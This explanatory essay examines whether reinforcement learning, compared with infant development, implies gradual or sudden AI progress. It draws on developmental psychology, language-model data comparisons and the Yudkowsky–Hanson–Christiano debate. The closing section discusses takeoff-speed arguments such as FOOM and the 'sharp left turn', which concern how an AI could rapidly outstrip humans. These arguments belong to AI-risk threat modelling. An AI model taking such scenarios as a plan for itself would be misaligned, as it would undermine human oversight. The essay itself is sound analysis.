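# The Infant Analogy for Reinforcement Learning: Can Gradual Learning Produce General Intelligence?

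## The argument from infancy and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training computer systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, but it isn't told which action was right. A training procedure then adjusts it so that rewarded actions become more likely. Infants seem to learn in a similar way. They wave their arms, drop things, fall over, and improve through small corrections over months and years. Some people conclude from this resemblance that artificial intelligence (AI) will mature slowly, and that a system which gets steadily better at one task will not suddenly become better than people at everything. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because infants grow into adults who can learn almost anything.

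The comparison between machine learning and animal learning is old. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described shutting cats in boxes with a hidden way out. A cat clawed at everything until it happened to open the door, and its escape time fell over repeated trials, in one example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that programmers build something like a child's mind and then educate it. Researchers still draw the comparison. *Learning while developing*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, described how infants become capable through "immense amounts of time-distributed, variable, error-filled practice". The talk added that much of this practice has no goal, which sets an infant apart from a system that maximises a number someone else has chosen.

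### How a reinforcement learner changes

Take a simulated robot hand and a rattle. The *state* is the situation the system is in: hand away from the rattle, or hand on it. The *actions* are what it can do there, such as reach, tap or shake. The *reward* is a number, here 1 if the rattle sounds loudly, after which the trial ends. For each pair of state and action the system keeps an estimate, written Q, of how much reward will follow if it takes that action. Q-learning, a method from 1989, corrects the estimate after every action:

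Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracketed term is the error, which is what the action now appears to be worth minus what the system had expected. The step size α sets how much of that error the system corrects in each update.

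Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for shaking the rattle starts at 0. Shaking ends the trial, so there is no next state and the error is 1 − Q. After the first success the estimate is 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. After the second it is 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19, and after the third it is 0.19 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.271. Each success closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink and the estimate doesn't pass 0.9 until the 22nd success.

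Reaching for the rattle brings no reward by itself, so its value has to come from the step after it. With γ at 0.9, the estimate for reaching is still 0 after the first successful trial, 0.009 after the second, and about 0.025 after the third. Because value moves back this slowly, long chains of actions take many trials to learn.

This is incremental learning, which consists of many small adjustments. Each usually changes behaviour only slightly, but a small adjustment can sometimes change it a lot. Suppose tapping the rattle reliably earns 0.25, and the system nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. It will tap, and shake only occasionally as an experiment, until the third successful shake raises its estimate for shaking from 0.19 to 0.271. From then on it will nearly always shake. Other RL methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so a small adjustment changes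 behaviour by a small amount.

The simple version also illustrates a narrow system, one that performs well only on the task or family of tasks it was trained on. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning with a table of estimates finds the best possible actions, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. But the table for the rattle has no entry for a spoon. Transfer, meaning improvement on one task from training on another, has to come from something the tasks share. Modern systems replace the table with neural networks, which use the same adjustable numbers for many states. This makes transfer possible, although the update rule does not guarantee it.

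### Cegłowski's argument from childhood

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski presented what he called the argument from childhood in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, published in writing as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He was responding to a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine reaches human level, repeatedly redesigns itself, and far surpasses humans in a very short time. Cegłowski listed six premises that the scenario needs. He used the argument from childhood to answer the premise that an artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics and could move into a redesigned version of itself "without having to re-learn everything on a human timescale".

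Cegłowski argued that minds do not arise fully formed. Even the smartest person is born helpless and needs years of dealing with the world and with other people. A fast processor would not help an AI much, because events in the real world take seconds or longer to observe, and the first AI would have only humans to learn from. He added that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, so the makers of an AI would have to look after it for decades before it could threaten anyone. He allowed that a machine might develop faster than a child, but said it was not clear how much faster.

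All of this is about speed. The argument from childhood does not mention RL, and it makes no claim that a system good at one thing will stay that way. To get from Cegłowski's talk to a conclusion about narrow learners takes some additions, and the full argument then looks like this:

1. Intelligent creatures begin helpless and become capable only through years of interaction with the world and with others.
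2. RL systems also begin without skill and improve by many small corrections.
3. Interaction with the real world takes real time, and faster computers cannot shorten it by much.
4. Among animals, the more intelligent species take longer to develop.
5. Machines resemble infants and young animals in the respects that matter, so an intelligent machine will also need a long development.
6. A narrow system that improves at its own task does not thereby improve at others.

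Conclusion: a narrow system that improves gradually will not automatically become superhuman across the range of human tasks.

"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task. It implies nothing about other tasks, so the conclusion has to specify the range of tasks it covers. Its meaning also depends on the word "automatically". If the conclusion is only that steady progress on one task doesn't guarantee broad superhuman ability, it is almost certainly true but not reassuring. It becomes interesting if it means that such an outcome is unlikely.

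Five of the six premises are claims of fact. Biologists can check the premises about creatures and animal species (1 and 4) without studying computers. The premise about small corrections (2) describes an algorithm, though "without skill" no longer fits many systems, because their developers first train them to predict huge amounts of text. How far real time limits a machine (3) depends on the task, and experiments can test whether gains spread (6). Only premise 5 rests on the analogy, but the argument needs it to connect the facts about children and animals to machines.

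The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, disputed the claim about real time. A child has one body and one stream of experience, whereas a program can learn from many streams at once. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) gives the example of an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. Those 100,000 visits are roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. By this reckoning, a system that learned from one year of the service's data would have some fifty thousand years of medical experience.

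The arithmetic is correct, but pooling increases the amount of experience without making any consequence appear sooner. If a side effect takes five years to appear, treating a million patients at once does not shorten the wait. Hospital records also contain what doctors chose to do, and a system that reads them has not tried anything itself. The reply therefore answers Cegłowski's "decades" where many short experiences are enough, but not where outcomes are slow. The premise hardly applies to games, simulations and computer-checked mathematics, because the whole interaction takes place inside the computer.

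### The same infant, the opposite conclusion

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of RL, also reasons from infants. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, not by imitation. He takes this as a reason to build machines that learn the same way. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, the company that Sutton and a former student founded to do this. Oak Lab aims for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, with no separate training phase and without losing earlier skills. Its stated target is a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

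Cegłowski and Sutton can agree on every fact about babies and still apply the analogy to machines differently. Cegłowski applies it to the time that development takes, while Sutton applies it to the learning process and its result, general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform well across the range of tasks that humans can do, including unfamiliar ones. Choosing between them requires knowing why infants develop this ability. The reason might be the brain they inherit, the variety of their practice, or the people who teach them. If it is mainly the inherited brain, an RL system that lacks an equivalent could practise forever and stay narrow. If it is mainly the variety of practice, broader training might be enough.

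A more awkward gap in the analogy is that infants are never narrow learners. A baby practises looking, reaching, babbling and sitting up within the same hour. Infancy therefore provides no evidence for premise 6, the claim that gains on one task don't carry over to others, on which the conclusion about narrow systems depends. Evidence for that premise has to come from experiments on machines.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

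People who say that AI progress will be gradual may mean any of these:

- *Within one training run*, each update changes the system a little.
- *Across successive systems*, each new one is only somewhat better than the last.
- *In effects on the world*, jobs, markets and science change slowly enough for people to adjust.

The RL update supports only the claim about training runs. The size of the steps does not limit how many of them fit into a day. Cegłowski's own talk illustrates this in a passage meant as caricature. Researchers build a robot that tells jokes, and one weekend it begins to recompile itself, becoming a little funnier each time. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. Every step was small, yet the people who went home on Friday return to a completely different machine. The point about step size holds whether or not such a weekend could happen.

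Steady progress from one system to the next can also have abrupt effects. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when they become common. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. It also describes the opposite case, in which a new audio player spreads to a vast number of machines at almost no cost but changes little, because everyone already had one that was slightly worse.

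### Becoming general and jumping

Whether a learner becomes general is a separate question from whether it improves in sudden jumps. A system could become general through long, steady improvement, or it could improve suddenly at its own task and remain useless at everything else.

AI Impacts measures jumps in progress, which it calls discontinuities, in years. A discontinuity occurs when a single advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the earlier trend would predict, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If the top program's rating had been rising by 50 points a year and a new program added 250, the discontinuity would be five years. The group gives the example of computer chess, where it finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years.

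The figure is uncertain even in this well-recorded case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), which later examined the same ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, dates the jump to 2008 and puts its size at four years' worth of progress. Part of the jump came from faster hardware rather than better chess programs. AI Impacts notes that the association moved some programs to faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. The estimate also depends on how one draws the earlier trend, which is a matter of judgement.

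The chess record shows that machines can pass the human level without a large jump in ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to that match. Yet the Swedish ratings, which cover 1984 to 2018, show no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Newspapers treated the match as a sudden event, but the programs on the list had been improving at a fairly regular rate, and none of them developed general intelligence.

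Measures that start from zero cause a further difficulty. The first scooter of a new model raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which on this definition is infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts excludes these cases. General intelligence might look like such a case if every earlier machine scored zero on whatever test people used for it. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should also show up in some broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. On that view, one should look for a jump in the broader measure. The group finds the arguments for a large jump around AGI unconvincing, partly because large jumps are rare in technology generally, but it considers the question open.

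### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creatures need years of interaction | Children who miss a kind of experience lack the matching skill | Newborns already have much of the skill, or pick it up from a few examples |
| 2. RL systems start unskilled and improve by small corrections | Skill rises smoothly from nothing during training | Most of the skill is present before RL begins, or it appears abruptly |
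| 3. Real time sets the pace | Systems with only simulated or recorded experience fail in the real world | Such systems reach expert skill in days and keep it outside the computer |
| 4. Cleverer species develop more slowly | The pattern holds across many species, after allowance for body size | Clever species with short childhoods are common |
| 5. Machines resemble infants where it matters | More capable machines need ever longer periods of interaction | Machines become broadly capable by a route with nothing like a childhood |
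| 6. Gains stay on the trained task | Large gains in training, none on unfamiliar tasks | Training on one task improves performance on very different ones |

Evidence on the last premise is the easiest to misread, because a system that does well on a new test may have met something very similar in training. In that case, its score is weak evidence of transfer. A fair test uses tasks that the developers kept out of training, and compares the system with a copy that did not receive the extra training. The amount of transfer shown also depends on how different the tasks are. A program that learns one board game and improves at a close variant has shown some transfer, but much less than one that improves at cooking or contract law.

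## How human infants learn, and how much data they need

Cegłowski and Sutton both describe an infant who begins helpless and improves by interacting with the world. Developmental psychologists have observed infants closely enough to check this description. It fits learning to walk fairly well and learning language less well, but it hardly fits newborns' expectations about objects and numbers.

### Learning to walk

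Researchers used to study infant walking by having children cross a mat in a roughly straight line. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, looked instead at what infants do when they play. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, reports that the New York University team filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months for up to an hour in a playroom with a caregiver and counted their steps and falls.

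The 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or one fall every 139 steps. Jarrett multiplies these figures by six hours, about half a toddler's waking day, to get 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day. At that rate a child takes a million steps in about ten weeks. The daily figures are rough because a toddler's hours at home may differ from an hour in a room full of toys.

Infants who switch from crawling to walking are clumsy at first, but they move much more than experienced crawlers and fall slightly less often per step. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares the two groups at 12 months. New walkers fell 32 times an hour and experienced crawlers 17 times, but the walkers took more than twice as many steps (1,456 against 636) and covered three times the distance (297 metres against 100).

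However, infants who switch from crawling to walking don't carry over what they learned about slopes. Experienced crawlers can judge whether a slope is safe to within two degrees. New walkers of the same age step over the edge of a 50-degree slope on three trials out of four, and an experimenter has to catch them. Even when the experimenter sets them down in a crawling position at the top of a steep slope, about half the time they stand up, walk off and fall. So even a learner as versatile as an infant can improve at one skill without improving at a closely related one.

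Infants hardly treat a fall as a penalty, though in RL it would seem an obvious one. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that infants rarely cry after a fall, go back to playing within two seconds, and move around as much as before. To find out whether this indifference helps, the researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot on paths that 75 infants had walked. They set the penalty for falling at five levels, from zero to 100 times the standard amount, and ran 12,500 simulations. The robot walked farthest and best with no penalty, and the advantage was larger on paths it had not practised.

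This result does not show that infants learn without feedback. The robot still earned reward for making progress, so a fall presumably reduced the distance it covered even when the explicit penalty was zero. The robot could also walk slowly before training began, and training only tuned the settings of its walking program, so the experiment tested whether it could improve a gait rather than learn one from nothing.

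The same research group had already used simulated robot football to test whether infants' wandering routes are useful practice (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, *Variety Wins*, 2018). They trained one team of robots on infants' paths, which curve, double back and stop often, and trained other teams on straight lines, circles or squares. Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches, and the infant-trained team consistently won. In a second tournament, between teams trained on different infants' paths, the team with the most varied practice did best. Varied practice made the robots' walking more adaptable, but walking was the only skill studied.

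### The vocabulary explosion

During their second year, children start learning words much faster. Psychologists call this the vocabulary explosion, and many have looked for a special mechanism behind it. Some proposed that children suddenly grasp that things have names, and others that the words children already know help them work out new ones.

In 2007 the psychologist Bob McMurray showed in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* that no such mechanism is necessary. Word learning accelerates if the child learns many words in parallel and there are fewer easy words than moderately difficult ones.

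McMurray simulated 10,000 words whose difficulties lay along a bell curve. At every time step each word gained one point, and the simulated child learned a word when its points reached that word's threshold. The average threshold was 4,000. To see the effect in round numbers, suppose that the standard deviation is 1,000 and treat each step as one exposure to every word. The number of words known after t exposures is then

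10,000 × Φ((t − 4,000) / 1,000)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. After 1,000 exposures the child knows about 13 words, after 2,000 about 228, after 3,000 about 1,587, and after 4,000 exactly half the list. The fourth thousand exposures add more than 250 times as many words as the first, yet no word has gained points any faster. The child has simply reached the part of the curve where most of the words are. Past the middle, growth slows again.

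McMurray also tried versions in which each learned word made the remaining ones easier, as the special mechanisms would. Vocabulary growth accelerated, but it also accelerated when each learned word made the rest *harder*. The same happened when McMurray based each word's difficulty on how often it occurs in English. McMurray expected this acceleration in any system that learns many things at once, including movements and concepts. If so, a sudden rise in the number of things a toddler or neural network can do is weak evidence that its learning process has changed.

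### Whether children's learning itself speeds up

McMurray proved that a constant rate of learning can produce the explosion, but recent data suggest that children don't learn at a constant rate. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed checklists on which parents had marked the words their child said. The data covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three checklists per child.

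In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, a month of listening adds the same amount to the odds at any age. If κ is larger, later months add more. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a one-in-eight chance of saying a word at 20 months, a κ of 10.6 multiplies the odds by almost seven by 24 months, making the chance about even. With a κ of 1, the chance at 24 months would be only about 15%.

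The exponent alone may not settle whether learning speeds up as children get older. It measures how steeply the curve for each word rises with age, and the curves would also be steep if a child learned at a constant rate but needed a large, fixed number of exposures to each word. Frank's other main result is harder to explain this way. Within each class of words, such as nouns or verbs, children had heard later-learned words far fewer times before saying them than earlier-learned ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

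Frank then looked for the same thing in language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Frank trained versions of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' exponents clustered around 1. Each increase in data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error, and the models showed no sign of getting better at learning.

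*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, in the Russian magazine N + 1) describes a network trained on recordings from a thousand days of infants' surroundings. Its vocabulary grew at the same pace as real children's. The two findings are compatible, though this one may look contrary, because McMurray's calculation shows that a learner with constant returns can also have an accelerating word count.

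Frank suggests that children get better at learning words because their memory and processing speed mature, and because they use the language they already know to interpret what they hear next. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, by Frank, Marchman and colleagues, provides some relevant evidence from 2,555 children aged six months to six years. In these experiments a child sees two pictures and hears one of them named while a camera records where the child looks. Children gradually became faster, more accurate and more consistent with age. Those who recognised words faster overall also tended to gain vocabulary faster. But improvement in recognition was not specifically associated with growth in vocabulary, so the link could have some other cause.

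McMurray's explanation therefore seems right but incomplete. Parallel learning would produce an explosion by itself, but in children, learning some words also seems to make later words easier to learn. This matters for the infant analogy because, under the simple RL update in the rattle example, a tenth success does not make the system any better at learning from the eleventh.

### What infants start with

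Experiments since the 1980s have made it hard to believe Alan Turing's guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Turing made this guess in the 1950 paper that proposed educating a child machine. Infants can't describe what they expect, but they look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists test their expectations by measuring how long they look.

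- *Objects.* In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box. They looked longer when it seemed to pass through the space that the hidden box occupied than when it stopped against the box.
- *Agents.* Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, and then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the old toy in its new place. They seemed to have understood the reach as aimed at a particular toy.
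- *Number.* Karen Wynn let five-month-olds see one doll go behind a screen and then a second. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll.

Infants can learn a lot in five months, so these results don't prove that the expectations are innate. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites infants' surprise at impossible events as an example of learning by observation. Newborns are a stronger test. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 sounds to babies who were at most a few days old, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes.

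Experience also removes abilities. Dupoux and colleagues point out that six-month-olds can tell individual monkeys' faces apart but nine-month-olds can't, because they have specialised in human faces. Infants likewise lose some sensitivity to the sounds of foreign languages between 6 and 12 months.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and the psychologist Alison Gopnik both reject the comparison of an infant's mind to a blank notebook, for somewhat different reasons. Tenenbaum, Brenden Lake and others argued in 2017 that infants have "start-up software", a basic grasp of physical objects and other people's goals that is present early enough for later learning to build on. A learner who already assumes that the world contains solid objects doesn't have to discover this from millions of images. The argument holds whether the assumption evolved or the infant learned it in the first months.

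Gopnik thinks children treat their starting assumptions much as scientists treat theories, revising their ideas about causes as they get new evidence, much of which children produce themselves through play. In experiments with a box that lights up when certain blocks touch it, preschoolers worked out which blocks lit it up after a few demonstrations. They needed only a few because they were considering possible causes, whereas a learner without such hypotheses would have to tally many outcomes.

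This weakens the second premise of the argument from infancy, that machines and infants both begin without skill. An infant can't walk or talk, but unlike an RL system that starts with random settings, it already has expectations that let it learn from a small amount of experience.

### Trial and error or imitation

In the September 2025 interview, Patel proposed that children begin by imitating people and only later learn from experience. Patel was defending the way developers build language models, which first learn to predict human text and then go through RL. Sutton answered "of course not", and said that in their first six months infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples. Infants may want to make the sounds they hear, Sutton added, but they have no examples of the actions that would produce those sounds.

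Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to prediction and trial-and-error learning, which humans share with other animals. On this view, anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

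Walking mostly supports Sutton. Dupoux and colleagues use it as their main example of learning through action, because children roll and crawl before they walk, even though the adults around them do neither. However, Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda write that nobody knows what prompts an infant's first steps, and list imitation and encouragement among the possible causes.

The evidence from babbling is less clear. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants' first sounds do not resemble the speech around them, and that children with hearing loss make them too. But in a 1988 study they cite, by Kimbrough Oller and Rebecca Eilers, hearing infants began producing well-formed syllables such as "ba" by about ten months, while deaf infants started later, some more than a year later. The delay could mean that infants need to hear other people, or that they need to hear themselves, which would again be trial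 and error.

The most direct evidence for early imitation comes from newborns, and psychologists have argued about it for decades. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues and opened their mouths after an adult had done so. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a much larger study that tested 106 infants on a range of gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when an adult did something else as when the adult stuck out their tongue. Meltzoff and others replied that the testing conditions had been poor and that the data, properly analysed, did show tongue imitation. Because the two camps don't accept a common result, newborn imitation gives Patel's side little support.

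By the second year, the evidence favours Patel. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. When the adult's hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When the adult had been holding a blanket closed with both hands, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands. The infants copied selectively, as if they had considered why the adult used the forehead. Words are an even clearer case, because no child discovers the English word for milk by experiment.

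Both sides can be right about speech because imitation and trial and error play different roles in learning it. Children hear from other people the words they want to say, but they have to find the tongue and lip movements by trial and error because nobody can demonstrate those directly. A language model has an easier task in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, because the text contains the exact output it should produce at every step.

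Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, later conceded part of this, writing that human imitation is not like the training of a text predictor. Patel also argued that text prediction and RL are continuous, because predicting the next word could count as RL with an episode one word long, in which better guesses earn more reward. This description is ingenious, but it leaves out that a text predictor is given the right answer during training, whereas an RL system is given only a score for its own answer.

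### Words heard and words read

Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Language models train on far more. Alibaba, for example, said it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or 675,000 to 900,000 times the upper limit for a three-year-old.

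| Learner | Language data |
|---|---|
| Child up to age 3 | 30–40 million words at most (Frank) |
| Child up to age 13, at Frank's highest monthly rate | about 156 million words |
| Frank's largest GPT-2 training set | 24 million words |
| BabyLM entry, main track | up to 100 million words |
| Qwen3 | about 36 trillion tokens |

The ratio depends heavily on the child's age. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares a typical training set of more than a trillion words with the experience of a 13-year-old, and gives a ratio of 1,000. At Frank's highest monthly rate, the ratio would be over 6,000. To match a trillion words by that age, a child would have to hear about 2,000 words a second, day and night. But part of the gap reflects how much more the models learn, since neither the three-year-old nor the 13-year-old knows nearly as many facts as a large language model.

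The BabyLM Challenge removes some of that difference. It is a competition to train language models on no more words than a child might encounter by about age 13, and it tests them mainly on grammar and language understanding. After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning entries did better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words, so fluent grammar doesn't require that much text. The models still had some advantage over children, because entrants could train them on the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

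A 2024 experiment by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used even less data, all of it from one child. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes how a baby called Sam wore a head-mounted camera at intervals from the age of six months to just over two years. The researchers trained a neural network on about 60 hours of the recordings, around 1% of Sam's waking life. The network had no built-in list of objects or names, and it learned to associate the images with the words caregivers were saying at the time.

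The researchers then showed the network four pictures and a word such as "ball" or "crib". According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, it picked the right picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It also recognised some pictures that did not come from Sam's recordings. This is a modest success for learning without built-in knowledge of words, because most of the test pictures came from the same footage as the training data, the network received the speech as written text, and matching a noun to a picture is a small part of what a two-year-old can do with language.

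### Explanations for the gap

One reply is that word counts leave out most of a child's data. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes of visual information a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is similar to the amount of text used to train the largest language models. The estimate usefully corrects the word counts, but visual data can't explain language learning by itself, because blind children receive none of it and still learn to talk on a broadly normal schedule.

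Another reply is that evolution did part of the training. Patel describes evolution as an outer loop of RL that produced an agent able to learn, which can then choose to imitate. If so, a fair comparison would have to include our ancestors' experience as well as one infant's.

Evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, which is at most some 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A training set of 36 trillion tokens is more than 100,000 times as large. Evolution also can't have stored the words of English, since a baby of any ancestry will learn whatever language it grows up with. It can have passed on senses, drives, a few expectations about the world, and an efficient way of learning, all of which are far more compact. If the efficient way of learning accounts for most of the gap in data between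 children and machines, researchers might find an equivalent, and the amount of data that machines need could then fall quickly. But if the child's body and companions matter more, there may be no single discovery that would have this effect.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* presents a framework in which children's advantage over AI comes from how they learn from information rather than how much they receive. Children take an active part in a rich social and physical world, which helps determine what they hear next, whereas a text predictor has no influence over the next sentence in its training data.

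Patel raises a related problem with RL on language models. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens attempting a task and then receive only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. An infant who takes a step and falls also feels the floor, sees the room tilt and perhaps hears a parent laugh, and can learn from all of it.

Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI models, once in use, learn "essentially *nothing*", because people do the learning for them. Engineers decide which data to collect, how to prepare it, what to reward and when to switch from one kind of training to another. A toddler with a new toy makes such decisions itself, choosing whether to shake the toy at random, watch another child play with it, or listen to an adult's instructions.

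They divide learning into two modes, System A and System B. System A learns from observation, as text predictors do. It handles huge amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns from action, as RL does. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a clearly defined reward. In children, each mode makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. An infant who has watched objects fall has less to learn by dropping them. In their view, machines lack a third component, System M, which would decide from moment to moment which mode to use and what to learn from.

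Patel points out that a language model can pick up a new task from its context window, the text it is currently processing, and sees this as something like human continual learning. The claim that models learn nothing in use is therefore too strong if it includes learning within a single conversation. But the model's stored settings don't change, so it loses what it learned once the text is gone, whereas a toddler who learns the word "ibex" at the zoo still knows it the next morning.

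## Human evolution and past technologies as precedents for sudden gains

Evolution also works by small changes. These changes accumulated for hundreds of millions of years without producing an animal that could build a boat, and then one lineage of apes went from stone tools to spacecraft. Some people consider this the best evidence that small steps can suddenly lead to general intelligence. Others think the history of technology is a better guide to AI, because most machines have improved fairly steadily.

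Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing in 2008, on a blog they shared, about whether AI would make sudden gains. Yudkowsky's forecast became known as "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his summary, in which an AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else around it within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

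A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only about seven million years ago. In a 2021 online discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Chimpanzees also can't drive cars, even at ten times the human accident rate.

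Yudkowsky's argument depends on natural selection adding a few genes at a time, each of which has to be useful straight away. Our ancestors' brains improved because they helped with chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Nobody's survival depended on metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet people with much the same brains went on to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can add many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

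If this is right, it counts against premise 6 of the argument from infancy, which holds that gains are limited to the trained task. It also implies that AI systems just below human level could be like chimpanzees, having most of the necessary machinery but very little effect on the world.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees multiplied neuron count by about four, as did the step from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second had dramatic results. Alexander also compares the time scales. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the time since AI research began in the 1950s is about one year. Alexander admits this comparison is forced, and AI need not progress at the same relative pace as evolution.

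### Hanson's reply: accumulated culture

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) agrees that humans crossed a threshold but places that threshold in culture, not in brain design. He argues that chimpanzees have some culture but too little to cross it. Humans had language, which made knowledge precise and easy to pass on, and their free hands and wide territories gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough of this support.

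The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom Patel cited against Sutton, has a similar explanation. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests, and better only on social learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said that human and chimpanzee brains look much the same even in fine detail. He would change his mind if their architectures turned out to differ fundamentally, or if experiments showed that a better architecture makes an AI system 10 or 100 times better, rather than perhaps only 10% better.

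If humans gained their advantage over other animals by crossing a threshold into culture, AI can't cross it again. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) calls the human advantage "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a related point about the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden leap in AI abilities. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, so passing it on could bring a huge gain. AI developers already keep what training has produced and build on it.

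On this view, AI systems just below human level should be nearly as useful as those just above it, since both can draw on everything people have written down. Hanson expects advanced AI's ability to come mainly from knowledge and computing power, so no single discovery should put one developer far ahead.

But language models still have a version of the defect Pope describes, since they don't keep what they learn in a conversation. Developers can partly compensate by training later models on records of use, but effective continual learning might still bring AI a sudden gain like the one culture brought humans.

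### Christiano's reply: what evolution selected for

Christiano responds in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. Designing technology and passing on knowledge hardly matter in a chimpanzee's life, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both. Natural selection does not favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others. A trait under no selection pressure can stay poor for a long time and then improve very fast once it starts to matter.

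Alexander compares human evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit from the start would not have had such a jump. AI developers care about usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early.

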